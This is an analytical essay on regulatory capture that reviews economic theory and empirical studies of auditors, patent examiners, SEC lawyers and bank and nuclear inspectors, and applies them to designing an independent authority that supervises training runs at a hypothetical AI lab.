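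In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large American firms had stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust in factories. He presumed they now liked the rule because the cost of complying kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss accept that this is possible, but the rule might also have survived because American law makes any regulation hard to change, or because the public wanted it.

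In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the same book, report that Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence in the records that existing stations had applied improper pressure, although later writers had attributed the refusal to stations that wanted to keep competitors off the air. The stations would hardly have needed to apply such pressure, because listeners and radio manufacturers wanted the same decision, which kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

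Another chapter, Daniel Carpenter's *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, lists several other reasons an agency's decisions might match an industry's wishes. The industry's interest may coincide with the public's, for example, or the agency may have sensible grounds for treating some firms differently from others.

### How an honest regulator can favour big firms

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, worked out one such case mathematically. Several studies had found that the US Food and Drug Administration approved drugs from large, established companies faster than drugs from small ones, as Stigler's theory would predict. Carpenter asked whether the same pattern could appear if no company had political influence or made better drugs than the others.

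The regulator in the model watches a series of trials in which a drug either harms patients or doesn't, and keeps revising its estimate of the danger. Approving a harmful drug damages its reputation for protecting the public, and a later recall can't repair that. If it waits, it learns more, but patients who want the drug grow impatient. Its best policy is to approve the drug once the estimated danger falls below a threshold. The threshold is lower when the regulator is more uncertain, so the drug has to look safer to be approved.

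The regulator's uncertainty after t years of trials is

S(t) = 1 / (1/v + t/σ²)

where v is the uncertainty at the start and σ² measures how erratic the trial results are. Part of v comes from the drug and part from the company, since some companies are more careful than others. In Carpenter's model, the company's part is 1 if the regulator has never dealt with it, and 1/(1 + M) if the regulator has already approved M of its products.

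Suppose the drug's part is also 1, so that v is 2 for a newcomer and 1.1 for a company with nine approved products. Suppose also that σ² is 1 and, more simply than in Carpenter's model, that the regulator approves a drug of acceptable danger when its uncertainty about that danger falls to 0.5. The newcomer waits 18 months and the established company 13, although their drugs are equally good and there has been no lobbying. Even a familiar company with a worse than average safety record gets a faster decision than an unknown one, if the record is not too bad, because the regulator is less uncertain about the familiar company.

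Big companies have another advantage in the model if they are the first to treat a disease, because the regulator cares most about patients who have no other treatment. If a disease affects 100,000 people and the first drug cures 60 per cent of them, approving it helps 60,000. A second drug that cures 70 per cent then helps only 28,000 of the remaining 40,000, so the regulator has less reason to hurry over it, even though it is better.

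Carpenter concludes that much of the usual evidence for capture is "observationally equivalent" to evidence for other theories, meaning the data would look the same either way. Carpenter's model doesn't show that real drug regulators are honest. Carpenter says political influence could add to the advantages of familiarity, and a company that benefits from both would be hard to distinguish from a company that benefits from only one.

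This weakens one check on a lab with a monopoly. If the authority refused an outsider's training run but approved a matching one of the lab's own, familiarity could explain the difference, because the reviewers would know from experience how far to trust the lab's engineers. That explanation should become weaker as the outsider supplies more evidence. In the drug example, the newcomer's uncertainty starts at 2, compared with 1.1 for the established firm, but after three years of trials the figures are 0.29 and 0.26. A refusal after that much testing would need a different explanation.

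### How much capture is too much

Even a correct diagnosis of capture doesn't settle what to do about it. Carpenter and Moss complain that economists have tended to go straight from finding capture to calling for deregulation, as if a regulator were either free of capture or worthless. They think capture is nearly always a matter of degree, so they distinguish weak from strong capture.

Moss and Carpenter put the distinction into a formula. Let B be the benefit of the regulation, K its cost, and C the amount that capture takes away. Capture is strong if

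B − K − C < η

where η is the cutoff below which the public would do better with something else. Otherwise it is weak. Suppose the lab's authority prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year when it works properly, and costs $400 million in salaries and idle machines. If the alternative is no authority at all, η is zero, and capture becomes strong once it destroys more than $600 million of the benefit. But if an outside regulator could produce a net benefit of $400 million, the limit is only $200 million. The same captured authority could be worth keeping in one case and worth replacing in the other.

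The formula measures capture by harm to the public, not by the supervisor's obedience. An authority that always did what management wanted would be only weakly captured if management wanted to catch most dangers to the public. But giving in to management even once, on a dangerous enough training run, could do more harm than the authority had ever prevented.

When capture is weak, governments should repair the regulator without damaging whatever has kept the capture weak. Moss and Carpenter suggest, for example, bringing in a wider range of experts or appointing internal "devil's advocates" to argue against the agency's preferred view. When capture is strong, governments should abolish the regulator or replace it, as France did with its medicines regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator. Deregulation makes some sense if an industry has been using the rules to keep rivals out, but if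 the industry has been weakening the rules, deregulation would give it the rest of what it wanted.

Moss and Carpenter suspect that most agencies suffer from weak capture and that strong capture is rare. They partly credit defences such as courts that can overturn an agency's decisions, newspapers that report on them, and a legal duty to publish proposed rules and invite comments. A safety authority that reviewed secret models inside an international organisation might have none of these unless its founders created substitutes, so this view is less reassuring about a lab than about American agencies.

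### A word that can cover anything

In *Corralling Capture*, the legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom thinks the term is losing its meaning. To say that a policy has moved away from the public interest, we have to know what a regulator serving the public would have done, and people can defend almost any policy as good for the public. Engstrom is even more troubled by the cognitive version of the theory, because an industry persuading regulators to think as it does looks a lot like ordinary competition between ideas. Engstrom is also unimpressed by the evidence for the older, material version, since large, loosely organised groups such as consumers often get their way and concentrated industries sometimes lose badly.

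Engstrom also asks what critics would put in place of a captured agency. If the legislature wrote more detailed laws, the same lobbyists would lobby the legislature. If courts took over, they would hear mostly from organisations that can afford to litigate repeatedly. William Novak's history of American regulation, as Moss and Carpenter describe it, supports this argument. Reformers set up independent commissions partly because business interests had been corrupting legislatures. The commissions reduced that problem but then came under pressure themselves. On this account, the economists who "discovered" capture in the early 1970s had rediscovered a chronic problem of American democracy, which governments have to keep managing and can't expect to eliminate.

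The example lab's council might face the same choice. If it suspected that management had captured the authority, it could decide on training runs itself. But management also talks to the council, and the council's members share the profits. This would help only if the council were harder to influence than the authority.

### Other ways to get a bad decision

Understaffing can leave a regulator with much the same record as capture. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) cites an estimate that American meat inspectors have about two seconds to examine a poultry carcass and 20 to 30 seconds for a beef carcass of 2,000 to 3,000 pounds. Inspectors working at that speed will miss a lot, whoever they sympathise with. Confusion about the law can have a similar effect. Government auditors found that the Bureau of Land Management had excused more than a quarter of its oil and gas drilling permits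 from a full environmental review between 2006 and 2008, often in violation of the law and its own guidance. This saved the industry money, but the auditors attributed the violations to honest mistakes over a new and unclear statute.

An agency may also have conflicting duties, as Christopher Carrigan argues the US offshore drilling agency did. Or politicians may want leniency for their own reasons. Moss and Carpenter describe research on mine safety by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who found that political appointees and public attention after accidents changed how strictly inspectors enforced the rules, beyond any influence from the mining industry.

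Someone who wanted to tell these explanations apart in the lab would need to look at more than the number of approvals.

| Explanation | How it might look in the lab | Evidence that would favour it over capture |
|---|---|---|
| Too few staff | Reviewers approve runs after skimming the reports | They also refuse safe runs by mistake, and make fewer errors of both kinds once the authority hires more people |
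| Conflicting duties | The authority also has to help the lab meet its release dates | Leniency ends when another unit takes over the dates |
| Weak mandate | The treaty lets the authority refuse only a proven danger | Reviewers apply the rule strictly and complain about it to the council |
| Honest persuasion | Reviewers come to share the researchers' view | They change their minds when the evidence changes, whoever presents it |
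| Fear of complaints | The authority avoids decisions that would cause a row | It gives way to anyone who complains, not only to management |

The explanation matters because a remedy for one problem can make another worse. Laffont and David Martimort argued that governments can make collusion harder by dividing supervision between several agencies, so the council might be right to split the authority in two if the lab's reviewers were colluding with management. But Moss and Carpenter think a split could leave each half even more dependent on the industry's experts if the reviewers simply lacked the knowledge to judge the evidence, as in McCarty's model.

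Researchers have seldom tested capture directly against one of its rivals. The economist Clare Leaver did so by comparing American states that shortened the terms of their utility commissioners with states that kept them long. According to the Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture*, the share of utilities facing a formal review of their prices fell from about 64 per cent in 1982 to 5 per cent in 1990 where terms got shorter, and from 57 to 25 per cent where they stayed long. If capture grew with long acquaintance, as Tirole's theory suggests, shorter terms should have brought more reviews. Leaver thought it fair to reject capture in this case. The result is better explained by commissioners avoiding reviews because an angry utility might expose their mistakes, though it could also reflect new commissioners still learning the job. The estimated effect, about 26 percentage points, is statistically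 significant only by a loose standard.

A weak mandate can itself be the result of industry influence. Shapiro points out that an industry can lobby for a law that protects it, and the agency then regulates badly because the law was designed that way. In the lab, management might persuade the founding governments to let the authority refuse only work that is proven dangerous. The reviewers could then be completely honest for ten years, and an investigator who questioned them would find no sign of capture.

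### When closeness helps

Reiss thinks the word "capture" has become an insult that ends discussion. When a supervisor and an industry have a close relationship, writers on regulation call it collaboration if they expect good results and capture if they expect bad ones. Supporters of collaboration also want outside groups to take part and don't want industry to dominate, but Reiss regards dominance as a matter of degree. If an agency accepts an industry's argument, an outsider can't easily tell whether the industry captured the agency or convinced it.

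Reiss sees three benefits in closeness between regulators and companies. Companies know more about their own operations than any inspector, and will tell a friendly regulator things they would hide from a hostile one. They comply more willingly with rules they helped to write. They can also warn of side effects the regulator hadn't thought of.

Reiss's main example is air safety. Since 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration has let airlines and their staff report safety problems in return for a promise not to punish them, except in cases such as criminal behaviour. This arrangement produced about 900,000 reports, with information that the agency could not have got otherwise, though a cynic could describe it as an industry gaining immunity. Fatal accidents became much rarer over the period, but Reiss doesn't claim that the reports caused the decline.

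In 2007 it emerged that Southwest Airlines had been flying many aircraft in breach of a safety order, some of them with fatigue cracks. An inspector at the same agency had apparently raised the matter in 2003, but the inspector's superior was close to the airline's managers. Agency staff let the aircraft fly and even told the airline when inspections were coming. A friendly relationship between agency and airline is needed both for airlines to report their own faults and for supervisors to ignore them. Reiss thinks research should find out which conditions lead to each outcome, and is somewhat reassured by Makkai and Braithwaite's finding that ties to the industry had only weak effects on Australian nursing-home inspectors.

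The lab could borrow the reporting scheme without the lax supervision. The authority could promise not to penalise researchers who report a surprising result within a day, while keeping its power to stop the run. The models of collusion support this, since punishing bad news gives people more reason to hide it.

Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, goes further and argues that a government may want a regulator whom industry can capture, provided industry can do so only by producing information that improves policy. In Tai's model, an industry can sway a regulator through plain lobbying or through work that also produces such information. The hope of winning the regulator over gives the industry a reason to produce it. Tai finds that the government should choose someone who starts out more hostile to the industry than the government is, but who responds to useful evidence.

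Suppose the council thinks six weeks of testing is about right. Management has little reason to do safety research if the head of the authority already agrees, and no reason if the head insists on nine weeks whatever happens. But if the head starts at nine and will accept six in return for better tests, management will pay for the tests. In McCarty's model, a sympathetic supervisor has the advantage because a firm invests more when it doesn't fear the regulator, whereas in Tai's, an open-minded sceptic has the advantage. The arrangement would fail if lunches and flattery worked as well as evidence, because management would choose whichever was cheaper. Tai illustrates the model by comparing two decisions by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so it still needs a proper test.

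### What the strict test misses

The first problem with the three-part test is that people rarely write down an intention to mislead a supervisor, or admit to giving in. Reiss repeats one exception from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. In 2000 the tuna industry lobbied the Food and Drug Administration over its plan to publish the mercury content of different foods. An official later admitted that staff had drawn the categories so that canned tuna would fall into the lowest one, to keep its "market share at a reasonable level". If Tirole is right about hidden transfers, supervisors and the people they supervise choose favours whose purpose nobody can prove. The test then works best against careless captors. Carpenter and Moss accept this weakness because they think false diagnoses are currently much more common than missed cases.

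Sceptics can't know how common missed cases are, since by definition nobody has found them. Engstrom, who otherwise sides with the sceptics, suggests that researchers may have been looking in the wrong place. They have mostly studied how agencies write rules, which in the US is a fairly public process with many participants. Engstrom would worry more about decisions in single cases, such as whether to prosecute a company, because few outsiders ever see them. Nearly all of the lab authority's decisions would be of this kind.

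Shapiro's presumption would shift the burden of proof to agencies that keep siding with industry. Shapiro adds that even if capture is infrequent, a single case can do enormous damage. That argument affects how certain anyone needs to be before acting, but it isn't evidence that a given agency is captured.

### How sure the council should be

Carpenter and Moss wrote their test for scholars, and accept that citizens and policymakers nearly always have to act on inconclusive evidence. Suppose the council suspects that management has captured the authority, and considers replacing its head and most of its staff. The reorganisation would stop large training runs for three weeks, at a cost of $210 million, whether or not the suspicion was right. If p is the probability of capture, H the expected harm that capture would do and R the cost of reorganising, the council should go ahead when

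p × H > R, or p > R/H

If capture adds a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would cost $1 trillion, H is $1 billion and the council should act once it is 21 per cent sure. If the authority supervised something less dangerous and H were $300 million, the council should wait until it is 70 per cent sure.

Even the prospect of a huge catastrophe doesn't justify acting on almost any suspicion, because a false accusation can also make a catastrophe more likely. New reviewers would miss things that experienced ones would catch. If their inexperience added a one-in-5,000 chance of the same accident, the reorganisation would bring another $200 million in expected harm, and the threshold would rise to 41 per cent. A bigger accident would increase the expected harm from acting as well as from not acting, so however large the accident, the threshold never falls below 20 per cent, the ratio of the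 two added risks.

| Decision | Expected harm it would prevent if there is capture | Cost | Probability of capture needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganise a supervisor of lesser hazards | $300 million | $210 million | 70% |
| Reorganise the lab's authority | $1 billion | $210 million | 21% |
| The same, counting new reviewers' mistakes | $1 billion | $410 million | 41% |
| The same, if an accident would cost $10 trillion | $10 billion | $2.21 billion | 22% |
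| Pay for an outside audit first | $590 million, after the cost of reorganising | $5 million | Under 1% |

The last row assumes that outside experts could repeat a sample of past reviews for $5 million and always find out whether the authority is captured. The council would then reorganise the authority only if the experts found capture.

Suppose the council initially puts the chance of capture at 10 per cent, and then notices that the authority has accepted management's last ten proposals. A captured authority would do that nine times in ten. An honest one might do it half the time, because management would drop its worst ideas before submitting them. The probability of capture therefore rises to about 17 per cent. That is far more than the council needs to justify an audit, but too low to justify a reorganisation under any of the assumptions in the table. Shapiro's presumption would be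 a good reason to investigate here, but not to dismiss 40 people.

Real auditors would miss some cases of capture. But if they never raised a false alarm, the audit would be worth paying for even if they recognised only one case in ten, as long as the probability of capture was above about 8.5 per cent. They wouldn't have to prove that anyone had meant to steer the authority. The council would need that proof to punish the director, but knowing which dangers the reviewers had missed would be enough to decide whether they should stay.

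## Do pay, appointment and future jobs change what supervisors report?

An audit of the safety authority is useful only if the auditors report what they find. In most industries, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, and collusion models predict that such an auditor will distort the report in the company's favor. The best test of that prediction took place among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

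### Gujarat's factory auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires its own auditor, who visits in three seasons, samples the waste water and boiler smoke, and sends the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The High Court, which created the scheme, allowed the board to strike off auditors for inaccurate reports and barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row. But regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants that gave a figure had paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. Auditing a typical textile plant properly cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors had probably not taken all the samples.

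Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system in an experiment covering all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit audits. For two years, 233 plants chosen by lot had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat one in five of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

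The other 240 plants kept the old system. Late in the second year the engineers re-measured a sample of those too, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, most of them only just. The engineers found that 59 per cent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the readings under the old system falsely showed compliance.

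The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent without recruiting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the fund paid them.

The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the board seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also enlarge the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped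 the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, re-checks and accuracy pay together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Some would probably do little alone. A central fund wouldn't help much if plants could still shop for a lenient auditor, and an auditor whom nobody checked could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. Two findings hint that accuracy pay and re-checks mattered, though neither comes from a randomized comparison. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the accuracy pay began. Audit firms that had recently faced a re-check also became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they thought someone might check there too.

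This is strong evidence for the collusion theory's main claim, that supervisors report differently when someone else pays and checks them. It gives less support to two of the usual remedies, rotation and the threat of a lost licence. The old system already had both, with rotation every three years, but more than a quarter of its readings were still false, since a penalty for lying does little if nobody takes a second reading.

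### Two predictions about the next job

A later job can be one of Tirole's hidden transfers, but economists make two opposite predictions about how this revolving door affects supervisors. One is that a supervisor who hopes to work for a company will go easy on it. The other is that an ambitious supervisor will try to look formidable, because employers want former supervisors who know the rules and can handle a hard case. The economist Yeon-Koo Che modelled both in 1995. Which one holds depends on whether the employer is paying for expertise or for favours and contacts.

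Evidence from the US patent office supports the leniency prediction. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave after a few years for the law firms that file the applications. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a former examiner with a law degree can start at up to $160,000. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to their future employers than to other firms.

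An examiner might simply have admired a firm's work and then gone to join it. Several further results make that unlikely to be the whole story:

- The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical unit, so examiners couldn't pick out a favoured firm's easy cases.
- Examiners were also generous to firms in the same postal district as their future employer, which had never hired them but might have.
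- The extra leniency averaged about 7 percentage points in years of weak job growth and 16 in years of strong growth, when there were more jobs to hope for.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Those who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

The favoured patents were also worse. Later patents cited them 21 to 27 per cent less often than others.

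Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that anyone made a deal. Examiners may just avoid annoying people they will soon ask for a job. If so, their leniency would fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, seem to fit the skill-display prediction better. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent later joined private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the agency referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether it charged the chief executive personally.

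When a case produced damages, they were larger if the SEC lawyer handling it later left for a law firm. The likelihood of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive did not differ. But all three measures rose with the amount of SEC work the future employer did. Moving from the 50th to the 75th percentile of that amount was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. On some measures, though, lawyers who left for firms with a lot of SEC work were softer if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if the new firm already employed many former SEC lawyers, perhaps because contacts matter more there than a reputation for toughness.

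The main gap in this evidence is cases that never reach court. The biggest favour a lawyer could do someone would be to drop an investigation, and the SEC doesn't publish the names of those it investigates but takes no action against. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this in highly publicised cases, which would have been hard to drop, and found none. Michael Smallberg, whose watchdog group had described several apparent favours at the SEC, did not dispute the findings. But in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, he doubted that one study could capture every way future jobs might affect the agency. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) still considered the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

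### When people leave the bank regulators

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators and counted who moved and when. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if banks hired them as a reward for leniency. The researchers prefer a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which people join a regulator to learn complicated rules and then sell the knowledge. If they are right, the danger is that regulators will favour needlessly complicated rules.

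This is weak evidence about any individual's honesty. A bank that has just received an enforcement order urgently needs someone who understands it, and might hire a regulator who had been lenient for years. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* has the same problem. It found that firms appoint 10 to 29 per cent more former regulators after a typical large tightening of the rules that bind them. That shows when firms want former regulators, but a firm in trouble might want them for their knowledge or for their contacts. Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve to some extent" and accept that it can't rule out favours in particular cases.

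Their figures do show that bank regulators struggle to keep good staff. About 88 per cent of those who joined a regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who joined two decades later, and better-educated staff left sooner.

### How both predictions can be right

The patent and SEC studies conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. deHaan and colleagues mostly compared lawyers who left with lawyers who stayed. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated a future employer and everyone else. Someone could be tougher than their colleagues in general and still go easy on one firm. There are hints of this in the patent data. Excluding patents granted to likely employers, those granted by departing examiners received 6 to 9 per cent more citations than those granted by their colleagues, which may mean that the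 departing examiners were better at their jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann also cite a study by Elisabeth Kempf, who found that credit-rating analysts gave slightly generous ratings to firms that later hired them, but were more accurate overall.

An agency's departing staff may be among its best, but it may still be a mistake to let them judge the people they hope to work for.

| | Patent examiners | SEC trial lawyers | Reviewers in the example lab |
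|---|---|---|---|
| Who might hire them | Law firms, including the one that filed the application | Law firms that defend companies against the SEC | The lab's research divisions, a few AI companies, governments |
| What an employer can see | The examiner's name on every letter | The lawyer's name in the court records, and the result | Everything, if the employer is the lab; otherwise almost nothing |
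| Who checks the decision | A busy supervisor who mostly just signs | A court, although 93 per cent of cases settle | The council, from a summary |

The lab is closer to the patent office on all three counts. Suppose that a reviewer who stops a training run becomes 10 percentage points less likely to get a research job at the lab, and 2 points more likely to get one at each outside company that hears about it. If the jobs are equally attractive and the offers rarely overlap, stopping the run helps the reviewer's career only if more than five companies hear about it. No outside company will hear about it if the authority's findings are secret, and there may be no other company doing the work if the lab has a monopoly.

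Publishing the reviewers' names with their findings, after whatever delay security requires, would give reviewers a chance to show their skill to future employers. This would help most if several serious employers existed outside the lab. Governments could become such employers by hiring former reviewers for their own AI agencies, but a reviewer who hoped for one of those jobs might then go easy on that government's favourite project.

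### Terms of employment at the example lab

The Gujarat fund paid auditors an amount that the plants couldn't change. The nearest equivalent in the lab would be a budget set by the council as a fixed sum for several years, which management couldn't change. Setting the budget as a percentage of the lab's spending on computing would help supervision keep up with research, but it would also give the authority more money whenever the lab ran more machines, and so a reason to approve bigger runs.

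The comparison does not hold for the council, which has its own stake in the lab's profits. If it votes on the authority's budget every spring, it can use the vote to press for leniency, much as a Gujarat plant could by choosing its own auditor. Fixing the budget in the founding treaty would protect the authority better, but the sum might be too small ten years later.

If management renewed the reviewers' contracts, the arrangement would be almost identical to the old Gujarat system. Having the head of the authority renew them would be better, but would make that person worth winning over. Non-renewable contracts would solve this problem, but all 40 reviewers would then be looking for work within a few years. The patent study suggests that they would be most lenient when the research divisions were hiring. Staff on loan from governments would have jobs to return to, but they would need to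 please a member state.

Permanent posts would remove more of the pressure from pay, appointment and future jobs than any other type of contract, but they would also keep the same reviewers working alongside the same researchers for decades.

The council could also copy the random assignment by drawing lots among the reviewers qualified to judge each run. With 40 people and several specialities, only three or four might qualify for a given run, and the director would soon know them all. Even so, neither the director nor a friendly reviewer could choose who judges which run.

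A stake in the lab's success is harder to defend. Suppose a reviewer holds rights to future profits worth $200,000. A three-week delay that lowers their value by 1 per cent costs the reviewer $2,000, which is easy to ignore. Refusing the lab's most important model might halve their value and cost $100,000. The reviewer would therefore have the strongest incentive to avoid the refusals that matter most. Reviewers who came from the lab's contractor might already own shares in it, so a ban on new awards wouldn't be enough. They would have to sell their shares or stay out of decisions that affected the share price.

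The lab could pay reviewers for accuracy, as Gujarat did with its pollution auditors, more safely than it could reward them for every danger they found. Auditors in Gujarat earned more when their readings matched a second reading, so they had no reason to invent pollution. At the lab, an outside team could repeat one in five of the authority's tests and compare the results. But engineers in Gujarat could sample the same chimney again ten days later, and everyone agreed on what the number meant. Repeating a test on an AI model would show whether the reviewers had run it and reported the score honestly, but not whether the test could detect the danger or whether they had interpreted the score correctly.

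Honest reports would also need to have consequences for the teams under review. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were the ones that had the most to fear from the board. If the council usually overruled the authority, research teams would have little reason to build safer models, however accurate the reviewers were.

### Closing the door

Sheila Bair, who headed one of the American bank regulators during the financial crisis, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they regulated, PBS reported. The usual objection is that able people won't take a public job that rules out better ones later. Tabakovic and Wollmann raise this objection themselves and warn against treating their results as a case for such bans.

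A study of federal pay suggests that supervisors care a lot about their next job and that moderate limits drive few of them away. Some restrictions on later employment apply only to federal staff whose base salary is above a threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined payroll data on 22 million employees and found salaries bunching just below that threshold, as though people were giving up pay to keep their job options open. According to Drexel LeBow's summary of the paper, the researchers estimate that removing all the restrictions would make regulators almost 3 per cent more lenient and increase the supply of labour to the public sector by only 0.07 per cent, while tightening them would reduce that supply by 0.14 per cent.

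Those estimates cover a large public service whose members can find many other kinds of work. A ban on joining any frontier developer could force someone who has spent ten years learning to train frontier models to change profession. A ban on joining only the lab's own research divisions would be milder, unless the lab had a monopoly on frontier development, which would make the two bans the same.

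The council could make a temporary ban easier on reviewers by paying them during it. If eight reviewers left each year and each received $400,000 to stay out of the research divisions for twelve months, the annual cost would be $3.2 million, less than the lab spends on computing in eight hours. But the ban would only delay the reward, since a director could still hold a job open until the year ended. The ban would do more good if reviewers also had to declare any approach from a research team and immediately stop reviewing that team's runs.

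The lab would struggle to find out from its own records whether such rules were working. To reliably detect a gap of about ten percentage points, like the one at the patent office, it would need more than 300 decisions about teams that later hired the reviewer, and as many about other teams. If four of the lab's runs each year came from a team that later hired one of its reviewers, collecting enough decisions would take about eighty years. The lab could find out sooner by planting faults in models, particularly if some of the models came from teams that the reviewers hoped to join.

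## Does working on site for years soften a supervisor's judgement?

Even reviewers with no interest in a research job would work beside the researchers for years. Tirole's theory predicts that long acquaintance makes favours easier to trade, and Kwak's predicts that it changes what supervisors believe. Supervisors also learn how the organisation works. American bank and nuclear regulators have both stationed staff inside the companies they oversee, so their records give some idea of the harms and benefits of working so closely.

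### Examiners inside the banks

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked the finance professor David Beim why its supervisors had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim and eight senior staff interviewed dozens of employees. The New York Fed meant to keep their 27-page report secret, but ProPublica later described its findings. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and managers weakened findings until everyone could agree on them. Some staff thought their colleagues deferred too much to the banks. Risk specialists complained that the "relationship managers" stationed inside each bank behaved like gatekeepers.

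According to Bloomberg News, the report said that in-house examiners relied on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs, and often thought that avoiding confrontation would help. They needed goodwill less than they thought, because the law requires banks to answer the New York Fed's questions. But supervisors also need to hear about things they didn't know to ask about.

One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The New York Fed already tried to move examiners every few years. If deference took hold in three weeks, rotation came far too late to prevent it, and new examiners were probably learning it from their colleagues as much as from the bankers. The quote was only one person's impression, but senior officials disliked it enough to ask Beim to remove it, and he refused.

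Beim recommended hiring outspoken experts. In October 2011 the New York Fed hired one, a lawyer named Carmen Segarra, and placed her inside Goldman Sachs. What she saw there worried her, and she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the New York Fed fired her, seven months after hiring her.

Many of the recordings concern a deal with the Spanish bank Santander, which was under pressure to hold more capital. Santander would pay Goldman to hold some of Santander's shares in a Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which reduced the capital Santander needed. Goldman told the examiners on a Friday afternoon, and the deal closed that Sunday. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called it "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to obtain a "no objection" from the New York Fed. A Goldman executive said the clause was there for Goldman's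 benefit, and the examiners moved on. One examiner later worried that too many questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future.

The other dispute was over whether Goldman had a proper policy on conflicts of interest. Segarra concluded that it did not. Silva pointed to a section of Goldman's code of conduct and spent much of a 40-minute meeting trying to change her mind. Segarra offered to submit her finding and let her superiors overrule it, but they wanted her to change it. A week later Silva fired her.

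The New York Fed says it dismissed Segarra purely for poor performance, and it "categorically rejects" the allegations about its supervision. Some colleagues had found her abrasive, and in the recordings she sometimes interrupts people. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her complaint was justified. Two compliance experts who had worked as bank examiners told ProPublica that Goldman's code would not meet the Fed's guidance on conflicts of interest. Goldman changed its conflicts policy after the recordings came out.

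The recordings are good evidence that the office discouraged firm conclusions, but they show little about the effect of long postings. Silva had worked at the New York Fed since 1992 but had never been an examiner before he led the Goldman team. He wanted to challenge the Santander deal, but by his account the New York Fed's general counsel, who was not on the team, "reined me in" because the Fed lacked the power to stop it. His restraint seems to have come more from a weak mandate than from friendship with bankers. Segarra had applied for jobs at Goldman several times, which does not seem to have made her lenient.

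### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried much harder to limit how long its inspectors stay. Until 1978 they travelled to nuclear plants from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, much of it reading records. The commission then began to post resident inspectors at the plants, where they could see conditions for themselves, check what the company told them and respond faster to accidents. Congress worried that daily contact would make them lose their objectivity, so the commission limited each posting to three years. It has changed the limit repeatedly since.

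| When | Longest posting at one plant | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and moving costs; no sign of lost objectivity |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Auditors' warning that forced moves would drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look at each plant, and experienced staff for other offices |
| From 1998 | 7 years, at first as a pilot | Savings on moving costs |
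| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty in filling posts |

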